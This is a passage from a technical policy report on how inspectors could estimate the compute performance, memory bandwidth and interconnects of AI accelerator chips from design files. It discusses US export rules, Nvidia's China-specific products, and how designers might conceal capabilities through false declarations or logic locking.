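
576 × 512 = 294,912 MAC units

The version of the H100 for large servers uses 132 of the 144 processors, and so 528 tensor cores. Nvidia gives 1.83 GHz as their top clock speed for 16-bit work. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, the peak rate is:

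528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion = 989.4 trillion operations per second

Without the doubling for sparsity, Nvidia's published rate is 989.5 trillion operations per second, which matches the formula's result to within rounding. A plug-in card with the same die uses 114 processors at up to 1.62 GHz. The formula gives 756 trillion operations per second for the card, which also matches Nvidia's figure.

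These checks confirm the formula and the figure of 512, but Nvidia supplied every number in them. An inspector would have to find the 512 multipliers among a tensor core's gates, and no one appears to have published such a count for any commercial accelerator.

The count wouldn't need to be very accurate for this chip. The server version has a TPP of about 15,800, so an inspector could miss more than two-thirds of the multipliers and still place it above the limit of 4,800. But for a chip with a true TPP of 5,000, missing one multiplier in twenty would put the estimate below the limit.

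The formula also assumes that every MAC unit can start a new operation on each tick. Most fast units can, even if one multiplication takes several ticks, because registers divide the work into stages as on an assembly line. But a designer can save area by using one small multiplier several times for each product. Inspectors would have to check the control logic to see how often each unit accepts new operands.

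### Several number formats and skipped zeros

The H100's tensor cores handle 8-bit numbers at twice the rate of 16-bit ones. Nvidia has said little about whether both formats use the same multipliers. If each had its own, an inspector would find 512 multipliers for 16-bit numbers and 1,024 smaller ones in every tensor core. Counting both sets would give a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct figure, because TPP is the highest value for any one bit length. The sum would be right only if the chip could run both sets at once, which again depends on the control logic.

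Shared multipliers cause a different problem. Engineers can build an 8-bit multiplier from four 4-bit ones and some adders. The hardware can then perform either one 8-bit multiplication per tick or up to four 4-bit ones. With two 4-bit multiplications per tick, the TPP is the same as at 8 bits, and with four it doubles. The multipliers are identical in both cases, so the 4-bit TPP depends on how many operands the registers and wires can deliver per tick and whether the circuit can use all four products separately.

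Inspectors could handle both problems by examining one format at a time. They would find the control wires that select the number format and fix them at the values for, say, 16-bit numbers. Software would then remove every gate whose output could no longer change or no longer affected a result. The inspectors would count the remaining multipliers, repeat this for each format, and keep the highest TPP.

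Skipping zeros causes fewer problems when working from a netlist than from a data sheet. In Nvidia's scheme, at least two of every four weights must be zero. The tensor core stores the other two with their positions, and selector circuits use the positions to fetch the matching data. This scheme adds no multipliers to the chip, so a count of multipliers gives the dense rate that TPP uses.

The selectors can still make the equivalence check fail. They sit directly in front of the multipliers, so software that draws the boundary slightly too wide would include them. Inspectors could also misread the company's declared rate. If it is twice their estimate, the company may have included skipped zeros, or the inspectors may have missed half the multipliers. They would need to find the selectors before accepting the first explanation.

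### Bounding the clock speed

Timing analysis gives the remaining factor, the clock speed, by finding the slowest path between registers. Suppose a signal on this path takes 40 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to leave the first register and 440 to pass through the gates and wires, and must reach the second register 30 picoseconds before the next tick. Ticks must then be at least 510 picoseconds apart, which limits the clock to about 1.96 GHz.

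Large chips have several clocks, so inspectors would need to find the slowest path among the registers that serve the MAC units. A slower path in a memory controller may not affect the MAC units.

The result also depends on the conditions the software assumes. Companies normally check that a chip will work with slow transistors and a low supply voltage, because they want to sell nearly every die they make. This gives a speed that almost all the chips can reach and many can exceed. To find an upper limit, inspectors would have to repeat the analysis with fast transistors and the highest voltage the process can safely withstand. The foundry would have to supply gate delays for those conditions.

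An upper limit from timing could still be well above the product's actual clock speed. Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at up to 1.98 GHz for general-purpose arithmetic but only 1.83 GHz for 16-bit work on the tensor cores, probably because the tensor cores use a lot of power when all of them are busy. An inspector who assumed 1.98 GHz and counted all 576 tensor cores would estimate 1,168 trillion operations per second, 18% above the published rate.

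Underestimating the clock speed is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it could clear a chip that should be controlled. The constraints file lists the paths that engineers allow two or more clock ticks, and those the timing software should ignore because they never carry a signal in normal use. Without that file, a path allowed two ticks would appear to have only one, and the estimated clock speed could be half the real one. A registry that collects timing files should therefore collect the constraints file too, and inspectors should check the exceptions that affect the MAC units against the control logic.

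## Reading memory and chip-to-chip interfaces

The circuits that connect a die to memory and other chips are easier to find than its arithmetic circuits. Every signal leaving the die passes through a metal contact on its surface, and the circuit driving it must sit close to that contact. Designers therefore put most fast interfaces in strips along the edges, where the wires to neighbouring parts are shortest. Inspectors with the layout could measure how much of the edge each interface takes up.

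Memory interfaces also vary less than arithmetic circuits, because they have to work with memory chips from other companies. JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, publishes the number of wires, what each one carries and the supported speeds. Many chip companies license their interface circuits (PHYs) as finished blocks from a few suppliers. The netlist may not show what is inside a licensed block, but the foundry still needs the block's shapes to make the chip. If the suppliers gave inspectors a reference copy for each process node, software could search layouts for exact matches. The search would miss interfaces that companies design themselves.

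### The HBM interface

An HBM stack and its processor usually sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains only wiring. Embedded Design Blog's *High Bandwidth Memory 4 (HBM4)* (2026) describes thousands of micro-bumps, tiny balls of solder, that connect the parts. HBM contacts are roughly 55 micrometres apart, usually less than half the spacing of contacts for signals that go through an ordinary package to a circuit board. A dense rectangular field of contacts near the edge of a die is therefore a good sign of HBM.

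The circuits under the contacts also repeat. According to JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire, an HBM3 stack has 16 independent channels and an HBM4 stack has 32. Each 64-bit channel needs much the same circuitry, so inspectors could tell the two generations apart by counting the repeats.

The size of the stacks limits how many fit around a die. A stack is about 11 millimetres wide, and the largest die that lithography machines can normally print is 33 millimetres long. Three stacks therefore fit along each long edge, or six in total, which is how Nvidia arranged the A100 and H100. Designers generally use the short edges for links to other chips.

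### From width to bandwidth

An interface's peak bandwidth in gigabytes per second (GB/s) depends on the number of data wires and how many billion bits each carries per second (Gb/s):

Bandwidth = width in bits × data rate in Gb/s ÷ 8

An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires running at 6.4 Gb/s each, which gives 819 GB/s. HBM4 has 2,048 wires. Its standard allows up to 8 Gb/s per wire, or 2,048 GB/s per stack, according to StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025). Some products are faster. Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, gives a range of 6.4 to 12.8 Gb/s for HBM4, and 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s as typical for HBM3E, a faster version of HBM3.

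These figures give the number of stacks that a chip needs to reach 6,500 GB/s, the memory limit in the January 2026 US licensing rule for China:

| Memory | Width | Data rate | Bandwidth per stack | Stacks needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 bits | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 8 | 6,554 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 1,024 bits | 9.6 Gb/s | 1,229 GB/s | 6 | 7,373 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 2,048 bits | 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s | 4 | 8,192 GB/s |
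| HBM4 | 2,048 bits | 12.8 Gb/s | 3,277 GB/s | 2 | 6,554 GB/s |

Three HBM4 stacks running at about 8.5 Gb/s per pin are enough to reach the limit. Six HBM3 stacks at standard speed give a single die only 4,915 GB/s, so with HBM3 only a package with several dies would be likely to reach it. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes such a package, with two dies and four HBM3 stacks beside each. An inspector with the layout of only one die would see half of the package's memory bandwidth.

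Inspectors could measure the width of the memory interface from the layout, but not its data rate. AMD's MI325X has eight memory stacks and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so each data wire carries about 5.9 Gb/s. At 6.4 Gb/s per wire, the same chip would exceed the limit. Nvidia used the same die for the H100 and the H200, but the H200's memory bandwidth is 43% higher because it has a sixth stack and faster memory.

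A cautious inspector could assume the highest rate that any memory maker offers for that width. This would overestimate the bandwidth of many chips, since the interface circuit may be too slow for the newest memory.

### GDDR, LPDDR and DDR

Other kinds of memory sit outside the package or on top of it, and connect to the processor through far fewer wires. GDDR is the usual memory for games cards, LPDDR for phones, and DDR for desktop computers and servers. Typical examples show how far they fall short of HBM:

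| Product | Memory | Width | Data rate | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | LPDDR5X | 64 bits | 8.5 Gb/s | 68 GB/s |
| Server processor with 12 memory channels | DDR5 | 768 bits | 6.4 Gb/s | 614 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 games card | GDDR7 | 512 bits | 28 Gb/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 6,144 bits | 6.25 Gb/s | 4,800 GB/s |

Each GDDR wire carries data several times as fast as an HBM wire and runs much further, so it needs a larger and more complicated circuit. To identify GDDR, inspectors would look for a few hundred large circuits with widely spaced contacts, instead of the thousands of small, tightly packed circuits used for HBM. LPDDR and DDR interfaces are harder to tell apart, and some licensed blocks support both. For classification, the total interface width matters more than which of these two a chip uses.

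The number of wires alone doesn't identify the memory. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop processor made of two dies, has 1,024 data wires to its LPDDR5 memory. Each runs at 6.4 Gb/s, so the total bandwidth is 819 GB/s, the same as one HBM3 stack. The inspector would also need to check the contact spacing.

With current memory, a chip practically needs HBM to reach 6,500 GB/s. A GDDR7 chip has 32 data wires and supplies 128 GB/s at 32 Gb/s per wire, so a processor would need 51 of them, while the RTX 5090 has 16. But a chip well below the limit can still be an AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's L4, which uses ordinary graphics memory.

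### Serial links between packages

Data usually travels to another package over serial links, which send bits one after another at very high speed, typically over a pair of wires. A lane has one pair for sending and another for receiving. PCIe, the standard connection for cards inside a computer, and NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, both work this way.

In a layout, the lanes form a row of nearly identical analog blocks along the edge. Many contain small metal coils, which help the circuit handle fast signals and are uncommon in the digital parts of a chip. Once software has found one lane, it can count the copies. The bandwidth in both directions is:

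Bandwidth = lanes × data rate in Gb/s × 2 ÷ 8

The A100 has 48 NVLink lanes at 50 Gb/s, for a total of 600 GB/s. The H100 has 36 lanes at 100 Gb/s, for a total of 900 GB/s. An inspector who compared only lane counts would wrongly conclude that the A100 has more NVLink bandwidth.

Published standards help less with chip-to-chip links than with memory. In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that all the major companies had their own chip-to-chip connection or were working on one. A company that controls both ends of a link can choose its own speed and wiring. Inspectors would probably have to rely on the declared rate, or assume the fastest rate that anyone has achieved at that process node.

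A large total link bandwidth suggests a chip for training large models, but it is good evidence of an AI accelerator only when the same chip also has large matrix-multiply arrays. A server processor with 128 PCIe lanes at 32 Gb/s has about 1,000 GB/s, more than the H100's NVLink, because it connects to many storage drives and network cards. Network switches have even more bandwidth.

### Links between dies in one package

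Dies that share a package are only millimetres apart, so they can exchange data over many short wires with simpler circuits. UCIe, a published standard for connecting chiplets, has two main forms. The form for ordinary packages uses modules of 16 lanes in each direction, with contacts 100 to 130 micrometres apart. The form for interposers and similar packaging uses modules of 64 lanes in each direction, with contacts 25 to 55 micrometres apart. At 32 Gb/s per lane, a 64-lane module carries 512 GB/s, counting both directions.

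The denser form of UCIe could look like an HBM interface, since both have many simple circuits under closely spaced contacts. The netlist would help tell them apart. HBM uses the same data wires for reading and writing, so each wire needs a transmitter and a receiver, while a UCIe lane has separate wires for each direction. HBM also needs extra wires for addresses and commands.

The distinction can matter legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule excludes links to other chips in the same package from "interconnect bandwidth" and counts links to memory in the package towards the separate memory limit. Some companies plan to connect HBM through die-to-die links, in which case the processor's layout would not show whether the link leads to memory or to another processor.

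A very large total die-to-die bandwidth is a strong sign that the die is only part of a processor. The two dies in Nvidia's B200, for example, exchange data at 10,000 GB/s. Inspectors who find such a link should look for the other dies before comparing the design with any limit.

Dies can also connect through their faces instead of their edges. In the MI325X, AMD stacks the compute dies on top of other dies that contain the HBM interfaces and the serial links. The contacts are spread across the face of each compute die. An inspector who checked the edges of a compute die for HBM interfaces would find none, even though the finished product has eight HBM stacks.

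### The 600 GB/s criterion of 2022

In the first version of entry 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that reached the arithmetic limit of 4,800 and also had, or were "programmable to have", a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more. The total counted both directions of every input and output, except connections to volatile memory, such as HBM, which loses its contents without power. Because the rule covered programmable rates, a company could not avoid the limit by capping the rate with a software setting that a customer could reverse.

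Nvidia had a strong reason to stay under the limit because it had disclosed in August 2022 that about $400 million of quarterly sales to China were at risk (Fortune, 2023). Its A800 chip had an NVLink speed of 400 GB/s, down from 600 GB/s on the A100. A company spokesperson quoted in The Express Tribune said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test.

The H800 followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics estimated its link speed at around 300 GB/s, since Nvidia would not disclose how the chip differed from the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained models on H800s, later gave the speed as 400 GB/s, less than half the H100's 900 GB/s.

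In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link criterion. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cites public comments, technological developments and a review of the old rule's effects. In the text of the rule, the bureau adds that it had learned that other chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. DeepSeek's experience supports this. In late 2024 it released V3, then one of the strongest models with public weights, trained on 2,048 H800s.

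Companies had also complained that the calculation was unclear. One asked the bureau to explain how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. The bureau answered that it was keeping the criterion and would clarify the technical notes, but the new entry in the same document did not include it. The answer appears to be left over from an earlier draft.

The bureau added performance density instead, so that buyers could not get around the rule by using more, smaller chips. The link speed criterion had been easy to avoid because a company can switch off lanes without reducing a chip's arithmetic performance. A treaty that counted a chip as an accelerator only if it had fast links would have the same weakness. Treaty drafters could still ask for link speed as supporting evidence, as the bureau now does for exports to China.

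Design files would have been of limited use for enforcing the 2022 criterion. Nvidia used the same die for the A100 and the A800, so an inspector would have counted 48 NVLink lanes on both. Classifying the A800 by its layout would have put it in the restricted group, which would arguably have been the better result given how well the slower chips trained models.

### Controls on HBM itself

A regulator can control the memory instead of looking for memory interfaces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added HBM to entry 3A090. The bureau said HBM is in "almost all advanced computing ICs destined for advanced AI data centers". The control applies to memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of its stack or package.

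This threshold separates HBM from other memory by a wide margin. An HBM3 stack provides 819 GB/s on about 121 square millimetres, or 6.8 GB/s per square millimetre. A GDDR7 chip provides 128 GB/s in a package of about 168 square millimetres, or 0.8 GB/s per square millimetre. According to the bureau, every HBM stack then in production was above the threshold. The bureau chose density over total bandwidth because a designer could get around a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The control also covers memory that doesn't follow a JEDEC standard.

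Once a packaging company joins the HBM to a processor, the product falls under the limits for processors instead of the memory control, as long as processing is its main function. HBM attached to a logic die that serves only as its control interface is still controlled as memory. Without this provision, an exporter could have added a simple interface die to each stack and called the result a processor.

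An exception for slower HBM includes an accounting rule that would be useful in a treaty. The exception covers memory below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, which includes some older HBM2 stacks, and applies only if the packaged product stays below the processor limits. When certain packaging companies return finished products, the exporter must count the stacks inside and compare the total with the number it supplied. If the difference is more than 1%, the exporter must resolve it before shipping the products to their designer or sending more memory. If it can't, it must report the difference to the bureau within 60 days of finding it.

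Treaty inspectors could use similar counts to check a registry. If a company registered a die with six HBM interfaces and had 100,000 of those dies packaged, it would need up to 600,000 HBM stacks. If it bought far more, inspectors would have reason to suspect an unregistered product. Siemens lists three companies that ship HBM3E (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), so inspectors could get much of the data from a few sources. They would have to allow for spare stock and stacks that fail during packaging, and look for other manufacturers.

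### Unused interfaces and chips without external memory

A product may not use every interface in its chip's layout. The H100's die has interfaces for six HBM stacks, but the product uses only five. Companies also switch off serial lanes to make cheaper versions or to avoid discarding a die with a small defect. The interfaces on a die therefore give an upper limit on bandwidth, and inspectors would need the package design to know how many of them the product uses.

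The absence of a memory interface is weaker evidence, because some accelerators use only on-die memory. A large model needs far more memory than one die can hold, so it has to be split across many of these chips, which usually have fast links to each other. Screening only for HBM would miss these accelerators.

Looking for fast links would catch more of these accelerators but would also flag network switches. In 2023, a company asked the bureau how to treat a switch or router component that met the limits in entry 3A090. The bureau replied that it had not meant the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or to components designed for it. Inspectors with only a layout couldn't apply a test based on the chip's intended use, but they could check whether it has matrix-multiply arrays.

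New standards will also change what inspectors should look for. JEDEC has been preparing a version of HBM4 for cheaper packages, called SPHBM4, with 512 data wires instead of 2,048. Each wire runs four times as fast, so the bandwidth stays the same. Its contacts are further apart than those of ordinary HBM, so software trained to find HBM by its dense contacts could miss it.

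## From the registered die to the finished product

A design file describes a die, but export rules and most proposed treaty limits apply to a product. The company may switch off part of the die, cap its clock speed or join it to other dies in one package, and it can decide this after the foundry has the layout. The product's TPP can therefore be a small fraction of the figure an inspector calculates from the file, or several times that figure.

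### How one die becomes several products

Companies disable parts of their chips mainly because of defects. Suppose a foundry's process leaves one serious defect per ten square centimetres, scattered at random. Nvidia's GH100 die measures 8.14 square centimetres, so only about 44% of the dies (e^−0.814) would have no defect. Selling only those would waste more than half the silicon. The server version of the H100 needs only 132 of the die's 144 processors, so Nvidia can also sell dies with a few faulty ones.

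Test equipment finds the faulty processors and records them in fuses, which are tiny memory cells that can change only once, when a burst of current permanently alters their resistance. Whenever the chip starts, its control circuits read the fuses and disable the listed processors. The company can blow the same fuses on a flawless die to make a cheaper model or to stay under an export limit.

The top clock speed usually depends on firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. Firmware can also slow down one kind of operation, such as 64-bit arithmetic, and leave the others at full speed.

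The layout contains the fuse cells and the netlist contains the circuits that respond to them, but neither file records which fuses the company will blow or what the firmware will allow. A registry would therefore hold the same design files for every product made from the die.

### The H200 and the H20

The H20 has the same GH100 die as the H100 and H200. Nvidia publishes the H200's specifications, and its H100 data sheet includes a slower plug-in card. The H20 seems to have no public data sheet. A would-be buyer, 12150073, asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?* and was told to contact the sales team. The H20's figures here come from a reseller's listing reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*.

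| Product with a GH100 die | TPP | Share of the full die's TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Full die, all 144 processors at 1.83 GHz (not sold) | 17,270 | 100% |
| H200 and H100, server versions | 15,832 | 92% |
| H200, plug-in card | 13,364 | 77% |
| H100, plug-in card | 12,104 | 70% |
| H20 | 2,368 | 14% |

Disabled processors explain only part of the H20's low TPP. The 41% in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* is relative to the top H100, which implies that the H20 has 78 working processors. If their tensor cores ran as fast as the H200's, the H20's TPP would be about 9,355, four times its actual value.

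A lower clock speed can't explain the rest of the drop in tensor-core performance, because the H20 still performs 44 trillion general-purpose 32-bit operations per second, about two-thirds of the H200's rate, with only 59% as many processors. Nvidia must have limited the tensor cores specifically, either by switching off three in four or by slowing them all down. It also cut 64-bit arithmetic from 34 trillion operations per second to 1 trillion. In the one synthetic test that Wccftech reports, the H20 was only 28% slower than the H100, presumably because the test made little use of the tensor cores.

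Disabling parts of a die also lowers its performance density, because the rule divides TPP by the area of the whole die, including the disabled parts. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives a density of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. A small die designed with the H20's TPP and the H100's density would have measured about 122 square millimetres and fallen in the upper tier of entry 3A090. The US rule is therefore more lenient toward a mostly disabled large die than toward a small die with the same TPP.

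### The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090 D

Nvidia's gaming cards are much closer to the limit. The RTX 4090 uses the AD102 die, with 128 of its 144 processors enabled. At its rated 2.52 GHz it has a TPP of about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800 that applies to gaming chips. At the end of 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with 114 processors and the same rated clock speed, which gives it a TPP of about 4,707. The full die would have a TPP of about 5,945 at that speed.

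The 4090 D would reach 4,800 at 2.57 GHz, only 2% above its rated clock speed. Owners often run gaming cards faster than that, but doing so doesn't change the card's classification under US rules.

The L20 and L2, the other two chips in the reseller's listing, follow the same pattern. The L20 uses AD102 and has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the density limit of 3.2. The L2 uses the L4's die, AD104, and has a TPP of 1,544, just under the limit of 1,600. The H20 is just under the 2,400 limit, so Nvidia placed three products below three different limits without designing a new die for any of them.

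*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported in early November that Nvidia already had samples of the chips, only weeks after the October rule. Sales began later than planned. A registry that recorded only new dies would have had no entry for any of these chips.

### How permanent the limits are

Changing the masks is the most permanent way to limit a chip. The company can leave out the wires that a block needs, so that no firmware could turn the block on. Inspectors would see the change, because it requires a new layout. But companies usually prefer to sort dies after making them, which doesn't require new masks.

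A blown fuse is hard to restore, but it only stores a setting that other circuits must apply. Many designs copy the fuse values into ordinary registers when the chip starts. If firmware can overwrite those registers, the limit set by the fuse is only as secure as the firmware. Inspectors with netlist access could trace the path from each fuse to the circuit it disables and check for an override.

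Firmware limits have a poor record. In 2010 AMD sold the Radeon HD 6950 graphics card with only 1,408 of its chip's 1,536 arithmetic units enabled. Owners soon found that on many cards they could enable the remaining units by installing the firmware of a more expensive model. Chip companies have since made this harder by requiring firmware to carry the manufacturer's digital signature.

In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent owners from removing the limiter. Within weeks, the company released a test driver that mistakenly removed it on some cards. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that restored full mining speed on most of Nvidia's limited cards.

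Some limits are designed to be reversible. Intel has sold server processors with accelerator circuits that the owner could activate later by buying a licence from Intel. This is a more worrying precedent for a treaty than hobbyists' workarounds, because the designer controls activation. A state whose own company designed the chip might not need to break any protection.

Nvidia hasn't said publicly how it limits the H20's tensor cores, and no one seems to have reported restoring them. The limit may be very secure, but inspectors couldn't infer that from the product's specifications.

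### Classifying the die, the product or both

Suppose a treaty followed the draft by Scher and colleagues and monitored any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. If inspectors counted products by TPP, an owner could have up to 106 H20s without monitoring. If they counted dies, every product with a GH100 die, including the H20, would count as one H100, and the owner could have only 16.

Counting products is more accurate for training, as long as the limits hold. If the owner restored the tensor cores on the H20s' working processors, the same 106 chips would have the arithmetic of about 63 H100s. Even without tampering, the count would greatly understate the chips' capacity for running models. Patel and colleagues put one of Nvidia's chips for China, evidently the H20, more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models. At that rate, 106 of them could do the work of more than 120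 H100s.

Applying the limit to dies closes the loophole. It also suits a registry, because inspectors could check a design before the foundry makes any wafers, though they would still have to assume a clock speed. The main drawback is false alarms. At a limit of 4,800, every product with an AD102 die would count as an accelerator, including the 4090 D. Two cards with the same name and speed could fall on different sides of the limit. Some RTX 4070 Ti Super cards contain the smaller AD103 die, which stays below 4,800 with everything enabled, while others contain an AD102 with more than half its processors switched off.

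Counting damaged dies as complete accelerators would also be unfair to companies that salvage them. A die with 60 broken processors can never reach its full TPP, but if the treaty counted it as complete, the company might have to throw it away.

The registry could record both figures, with one entry for the die at full capacity and a linked entry for each product. The product's entry would state its TPP, the number of working processors, and whether masks, fuses or firmware impose each limit. Inspectors could accept the product's lower figure if the limits were set in the masks, or in fuses if the netlist showed no override. For limits that depend on firmware or a clock setting, they would use the die's figure. This seems the best of the three options, though it would still flag many harmless gaming cards, and companies would have to register every new model.

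The Bureau of Industry and Security already collects some of this for exports to China under the January 2026 rule. Besides the performance figures, the exporter must state the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP and explain any changes to the model's specifications since its launch. The testing laboratory, not the exporter, chooses the samples. A treaty body could ask for the same information, and a reported change in specifications would be a good reason to test the product again.

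### When several dies form one product

Disabling parts of a die makes the finished product weaker than the design file suggests, while combining dies as chiplets makes it stronger. For example, a 5 nm die of 80 square millimetres with the H200's performance density is by itself below the TPP limit of 1,600 and well below the limit of 30 billion transistors.

| | One die | Two dies | Four dies |
|---|---|---|---|
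| TPP | 1,556 | 3,112 | 6,224 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Approximated transistor count | 11 billion | 22 billion | 44 billion |
| In the upper tier of 3A090? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 30 billion transistors? | No | No | Yes |

The density stays the same because TPP and area grow in proportion. In a real package it would be slightly lower, because the dies need room for the links between them.

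The Bureau of Industry and Security applies its TPP and transistor limits to the finished package because of designs like these. Adding up the transistors identifies the four-die package but not the two-die one, although both are in the upper tier.

AMD's MI325X shows that a powerful product can be made of dies that look harmless individually. It has eight compute dies of about 115 square millimetres each, made at 5 nm. By the area formula, each has only about 16 billion transistors, and none has an HBM interface, because that is on the four dies underneath. Yet each compute die contributes about 2,600 to the product's TPP of 20,900. AMD makes the dies underneath at 6 nm with non-planar transistors, so their area counts towards the performance density. This lowers it from about 23 for the compute dies alone to about 8.7 for the whole product.

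Inspectors can account for disabled processors by counting every processor in the die's layout, including those disabled in the finished product. This method does not give a clear total for a chiplet, because the layout does not limit how many dies can be combined in a package. The link circuits show how many neighbours a die can connect to directly, but a die with links on two opposite sides could in principle sit in a row of any length. Inspectors would have to assume a largest plausible package or wait for the package design.

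Adding up the dies in a package also leaves a gap for boards and computers. Under US rules, their classification generally depends on whether they contain a controlled chip, so a company could put many packages on one board, each just below the limits. The November 2026 rule adds up TPP across a data centre, or across several that work as one. But according to Morrison Foerster, it covers only items already in the controlled categories, so chips below the limits would seem to be exempt, no matter how many a data centre has. A treaty limit on clusters could close this gap by counting every chip.

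### Packaging records

The most useful additional file is the design of the interposer that joins the dies. Interposers are made with masks, so they have layout files that a registry could store just as it stores those of other chips. Inspectors could use this file to count the places for processor dies and HBM stacks, compare each group of contacts with the registered dies, and trace which dies the wires connect. Some packages use small silicon bridges or layers of wiring in plastic instead, so the rules would have to cover those too.

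The interposer doesn't show what the packaging company puts in each position. A position for an HBM stack may hold a blank piece of silicon that only provides mechanical support. To check what is there, inspectors would need the assembly drawing, which shows the part at each position and its orientation, and the parts list, which gives part numbers and quantities. The design of the package substrate, the board beneath the interposer, would show the connections that leave the package. To link the finished product to its TPP, inspectors would also need the test records, including the fuse settings.

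US rules require only some of this information. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a packaging company that applies for approved status must list the advanced logic chips it expects to handle, with their performance specifications, and allow visits by US officials. Foundries must report every quarter on the chips they make for authorised designers, giving product names, quantities and, if known, model numbers. Neither requirement covers interposer layouts or assembly drawings.

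Inspectors could check the declared number of dies per package by comparing the number of dies shipped with the number of packages returned. If a foundry ships 100,000 working dies for a product declared to have two dies per package, the packaging company should return nearly 50,000 packages after losses. If it returns only 24,000 and can't account for the missing dies, it may be putting four dies in each package, or some of the dies may have gone elsewhere.

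## What a designer could conceal in the design file

The inspection methods described so far assume that a company files its real design in the ordinary form. A state that wanted accelerators outside the treaty could make the file misleading or hard to read. Chip companies already do some of this to stop foundries and rivals from copying their circuits, so researchers have published the overhead of several methods. None of that work concerns treaty inspection, and nearly all the test circuits are tiny compared with an accelerator.

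### False declarations

The easiest method is to lie on the registration form. A company could register an accelerator as a processor for mobile-phone base stations, which also do a lot of matrix arithmetic. The lie doesn't change the layout or netlist, so inspectors could ignore the declared purpose and apply the limits to the hardware they find. Drafters would then have to give up exemptions based on intended use, such as the US exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

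A false clock speed is harder to detect, because only timing analysis would expose it, and timing analysis requires the netlist. Inspectors with only the layout could examine the power wiring. Power consumption rises at least in proportion to clock speed, so a design meant for 1.5 GHz needs roughly twice the power wiring of one meant for 0.7 GHz. But designers leave generous margins, so extra wiring would only be a reason for suspicion.

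A company could also leave a number format out of its declaration, such as a fast 4-bit mode that doubles the chip's TPP. Inspectors with the netlist would find the mode by examining each format in turn. If they had only the layout, they would have to assume that such a mode might exist.

### Names and hierarchy

A designer can strip out names and flatten the hierarchy with almost no effort, but this hides little. The inspector still has every shape and connection, and can still find the repeated blocks and prove what one copy computes.

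Karadağ and colleagues found that most published methods cover only the early steps of analysing a netlist, such as grouping gates and identifying modules. Experts still have to do a lot of manual work to determine what the modules do together. This gap matters less for classification than for finding security flaws, because an inspector who has proved that a block contains 50,000 multipliers doesn't need to know what the rest of the chip does with the results.

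Even if a registry required companies to file netlists with the names left in, a company could rename `mac_unit` to `packet_filter`. Inspectors should therefore use names only to decide where to look first.

### Logic locking

Logic locking adds gates that make a circuit work correctly only with a secret key. In the simplest version, the designer inserts an XOR gate into a wire and connects the gate's other input to one bit of the key. The gate passes the signal unchanged if that bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The design company loads the key after fabrication, so a foundry that makes extra chips can't use them.

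An inspector without the key could not prove that a locked block multiplies, because it doesn't multiply with most keys. The design file would still show the block's area, its repetition and most of its gates.

Commonly used locks have a poor record against attacks. In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026) locked four test circuits with each of four established methods, using 128 key bits each time. Known attacks broke all 16 locked circuits, in 19 seconds to about six hours. According to *TLGLock* (2025), locks generally either use a lot of area and power or resist few attacks.

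Many of these attacks need a working chip. A SAT solver finds an input on which two keys give different outputs, and the attacker tries that input on the chip and discards the keys that gave the wrong answer. No working chip exists yet when a company registers a new design, so inspectors would have to use attacks that need only the netlist. Alrahis and colleagues describe one called MuxLink, for locks that hide which of two wires is the real one. It learns from the unlocked part of a chip how gates are usually connected, then predicts the hidden connections. It works because modern chips contain so much repetition, and accelerators have more of it than most.

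Aksoy and colleagues also built a stronger lock, in which an encryption circuit supplies part of the key. No attack broke it within three days. A treaty body's inspectors could keep trying for months, but they could not count on success.

They might not need to find the key, since recognising a multiplier is easier than unlocking it. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GNN-RE, the neural network that labels gates by function, works on locked circuits. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 72% without a lock, 60% and 57% with two established locks, and 29% with a third. It fell to 26% with the paper's own method, which encrypts the choice of gates throughout the circuit. The two weaker locks therefore hid little about a circuit's function, at least from this classifier, while the two stronger ones hid a good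 deal. None of the circuits had more than about 10,700 gates.

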